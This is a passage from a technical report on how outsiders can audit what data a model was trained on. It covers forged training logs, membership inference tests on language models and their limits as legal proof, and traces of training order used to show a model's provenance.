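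The same problem arises when someone is accused of training a model on a particular example. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) report in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that at least 87.8 percent of the examples in one standard image collection, and 98.8 percent in another, were ones a model's owner could plausibly deny using. They report that this was not true of unusual examples.

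How much this matters in practice depends on how easily a developer can find substitutes. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples would produce nearly the same update as a given one. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance ε. For a broader class of models, under some assumptions about smoothness, it is at most of the order of:

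ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on how the model's gradients vary. If d is 10 and r is 2, dividing the tolerance by 10 makes this bound 10,000 times smaller.

An ordinary example is therefore very unlikely to be a good substitute by chance. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would need strange data that a statistical test could in principle detect. They also cite Suliman and colleagues, who found that errors in forged steps are usually larger than those caused by hardware. These results make large-scale forgery look difficult, particularly if the verifier can insist on an exact match. The results don't contradict Thudi and colleagues, because substitutes can exist even if they are very rare, and real files do contain duplicates.

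A simpler safeguard prevents the lender from choosing substitutes afterwards. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to its random seed before training, which fixes the order of its data. They write that this rules out the known forgeries.

### Testing whether a model has seen an example

If the lender refuses to hand over its log, the regulator can use membership inference to test whether the network responds to the broker's borrowers as it does to examples from its training data. This method estimates only whether an example was in the training data, while an influence score estimates how the example affected the model.

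Most recent studies concern language models, so suppose a newspaper suspects that the supplier of the lender's chatbot trained it on the newspaper's articles. The simplest test checks whether the model predicts an article's words unusually well. Some articles are easy to predict, so stronger tests compare the result with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on the article. If both models have a loss of 1.5 (a lower loss means better prediction), the article is probably just easy. If the loss is 2.0 in the suspected model and 2.3 in the reference model, the suspected model may have been trained on the article.

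Researchers measure these tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text not used in training, so guessing gives 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no attack significantly better than guessing on Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, gave the attacker far more resources, training over 4,000 models and using 128 reference models for each attack. With one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC was at most 0.699, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion parameters. In one small model, going through half the data twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

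The best-controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Ai2's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages, so it served as an almost perfect reference model.

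For documents that the model saw only once, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other documents, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. If the supplier trained on 100 of the newspaper's 1,000 articles, the test would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 9 at these rates. A better statistic and separate thresholds for each type of document raised the catch rate to 31.4 percent. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

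In the experiment, the model also became better at predicting papers from a research archive that had never been inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. Its log-likelihood on these papers rose by 0.042 per token, more than the extra 0.023 gained by inserting a particular paper. A newspaper that only compared the two models could therefore conclude that the supplier had used an article when it had used similar ones.

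Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because the errors average out. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained in a different data order, and 87 when they had only the published checkpoint from before this stage. Repetition also made papers easier to detect, and the test caught most papers that the model had seen somewhere between four and eight times. These results come from one model and one stage of training.

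Fine-tuning data are easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826, and on one dataset its attack identified 19.8 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other texts. So a former customer might have a better chance of showing that the lender fine-tuned its chatbot on her conversations than the newspaper has against the supplier.

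### Whether membership inference can serve as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference tests can't give a court reliable evidence about a commercial model. A judge would need to know how often a test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the article in question. Measuring that would require retraining the supplier's model without that article, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do it.

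The usual shortcut is to try the test on articles published after the model's training, but newer articles mention different people and events. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers separated old texts from new ones better than the published attacks did, without using the model at all. Their own experiment avoided this problem by using coin flips. A newspaper that published all its articles years ago has no comparison group chosen this way.

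Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag close neighbors of real training examples, which gives an accused developer grounds to challenge the result. A dishonest developer could also paraphrase texts before training on them. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), current tests depend too heavily on wording to detect this reliably.

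Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence. For one, the newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, and later ranks all possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the real number, the chance that this number ranks among the best k of N possibilities is at most k/N. For a place in the top 1,000 out of a billion, that is at most one in a million. They also accept watermarks, which the newspaper must also add before publishing, and long passages that the model reproduces, since it is unlikely to write those by chance.

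### Traces of training order

A finished model also retains some information about the order of its training data, because models tend to remember later examples slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one language model descends from another. The test measures how well the suspected descendant predicts examples from the original model's training data, then calculates the rank correlation between those results and the order in which the original was trained on the examples. If the original developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's results would correlate with that order only by chance, so the risk of a false alarm is known exactly.

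The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make them detectable. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples and ten standard errors with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. Fine-tuning had made the three models with the weakest evidence much worse at predicting ordinary text.

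The test also exposed an apparent error in a model's documentation. One Pythia model was reportedly trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the data in the version with duplicates. A match this strong would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

If the supplier claims to have built the lender's chatbot from scratch, this test could show that the chatbot started from an Olmo model, but not what the supplier added afterwards. The test also requires the original model's training data in the order it was used, which few developers publish. When the researchers had only a sample of a model's text and couldn't query the model, they needed several hundred thousand tokens, or a few hundred if they could repeat the last part of the original training with the data reshuffled.

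Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found traces of training order in a model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people in sequence, replacing the 16,000 names with made-up ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including people the classifier had not been trained on. After the model was trained for 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

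This position on the line is not a reliable date, because training on an old set again moved it to the recent end, and training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also made it look more recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in several models with up to 8 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. An investigator would also need examples whose training stage she already knew, to learn what early and late look like.

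### Which checks need the developer's cooperation

| Check | What the outsider needs | Whose cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing selected steps | Checkpoints, training data in order, settings | The developer's |
| Exact retraining on other hardware | Training data, settings, seeds, rounding log | The developer's |
| Membership inference | The model's word probabilities, comparable texts, a close reference model | Nobody's, if the model returns probabilities |
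| Random numbers added to texts | Numbers added before training, the model's word probabilities | Nobody's, if the model returns probabilities |
| Test of descent | The original model's data in order, answers from the suspected descendant | The original developer's, unless it has published the data |
| Recency in activations | Parameters, examples from known stages | The developer's, unless it has published both |

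A regulator may be able to demand the lender's cooperation, but the lender can't hand over checkpoints it never saved. If it kept only the final parameters in May, she can still test the network for signs that it was trained on the broker's borrowers. Finding none would not clear the lender, because these tests miss most examples that were used only once in training.
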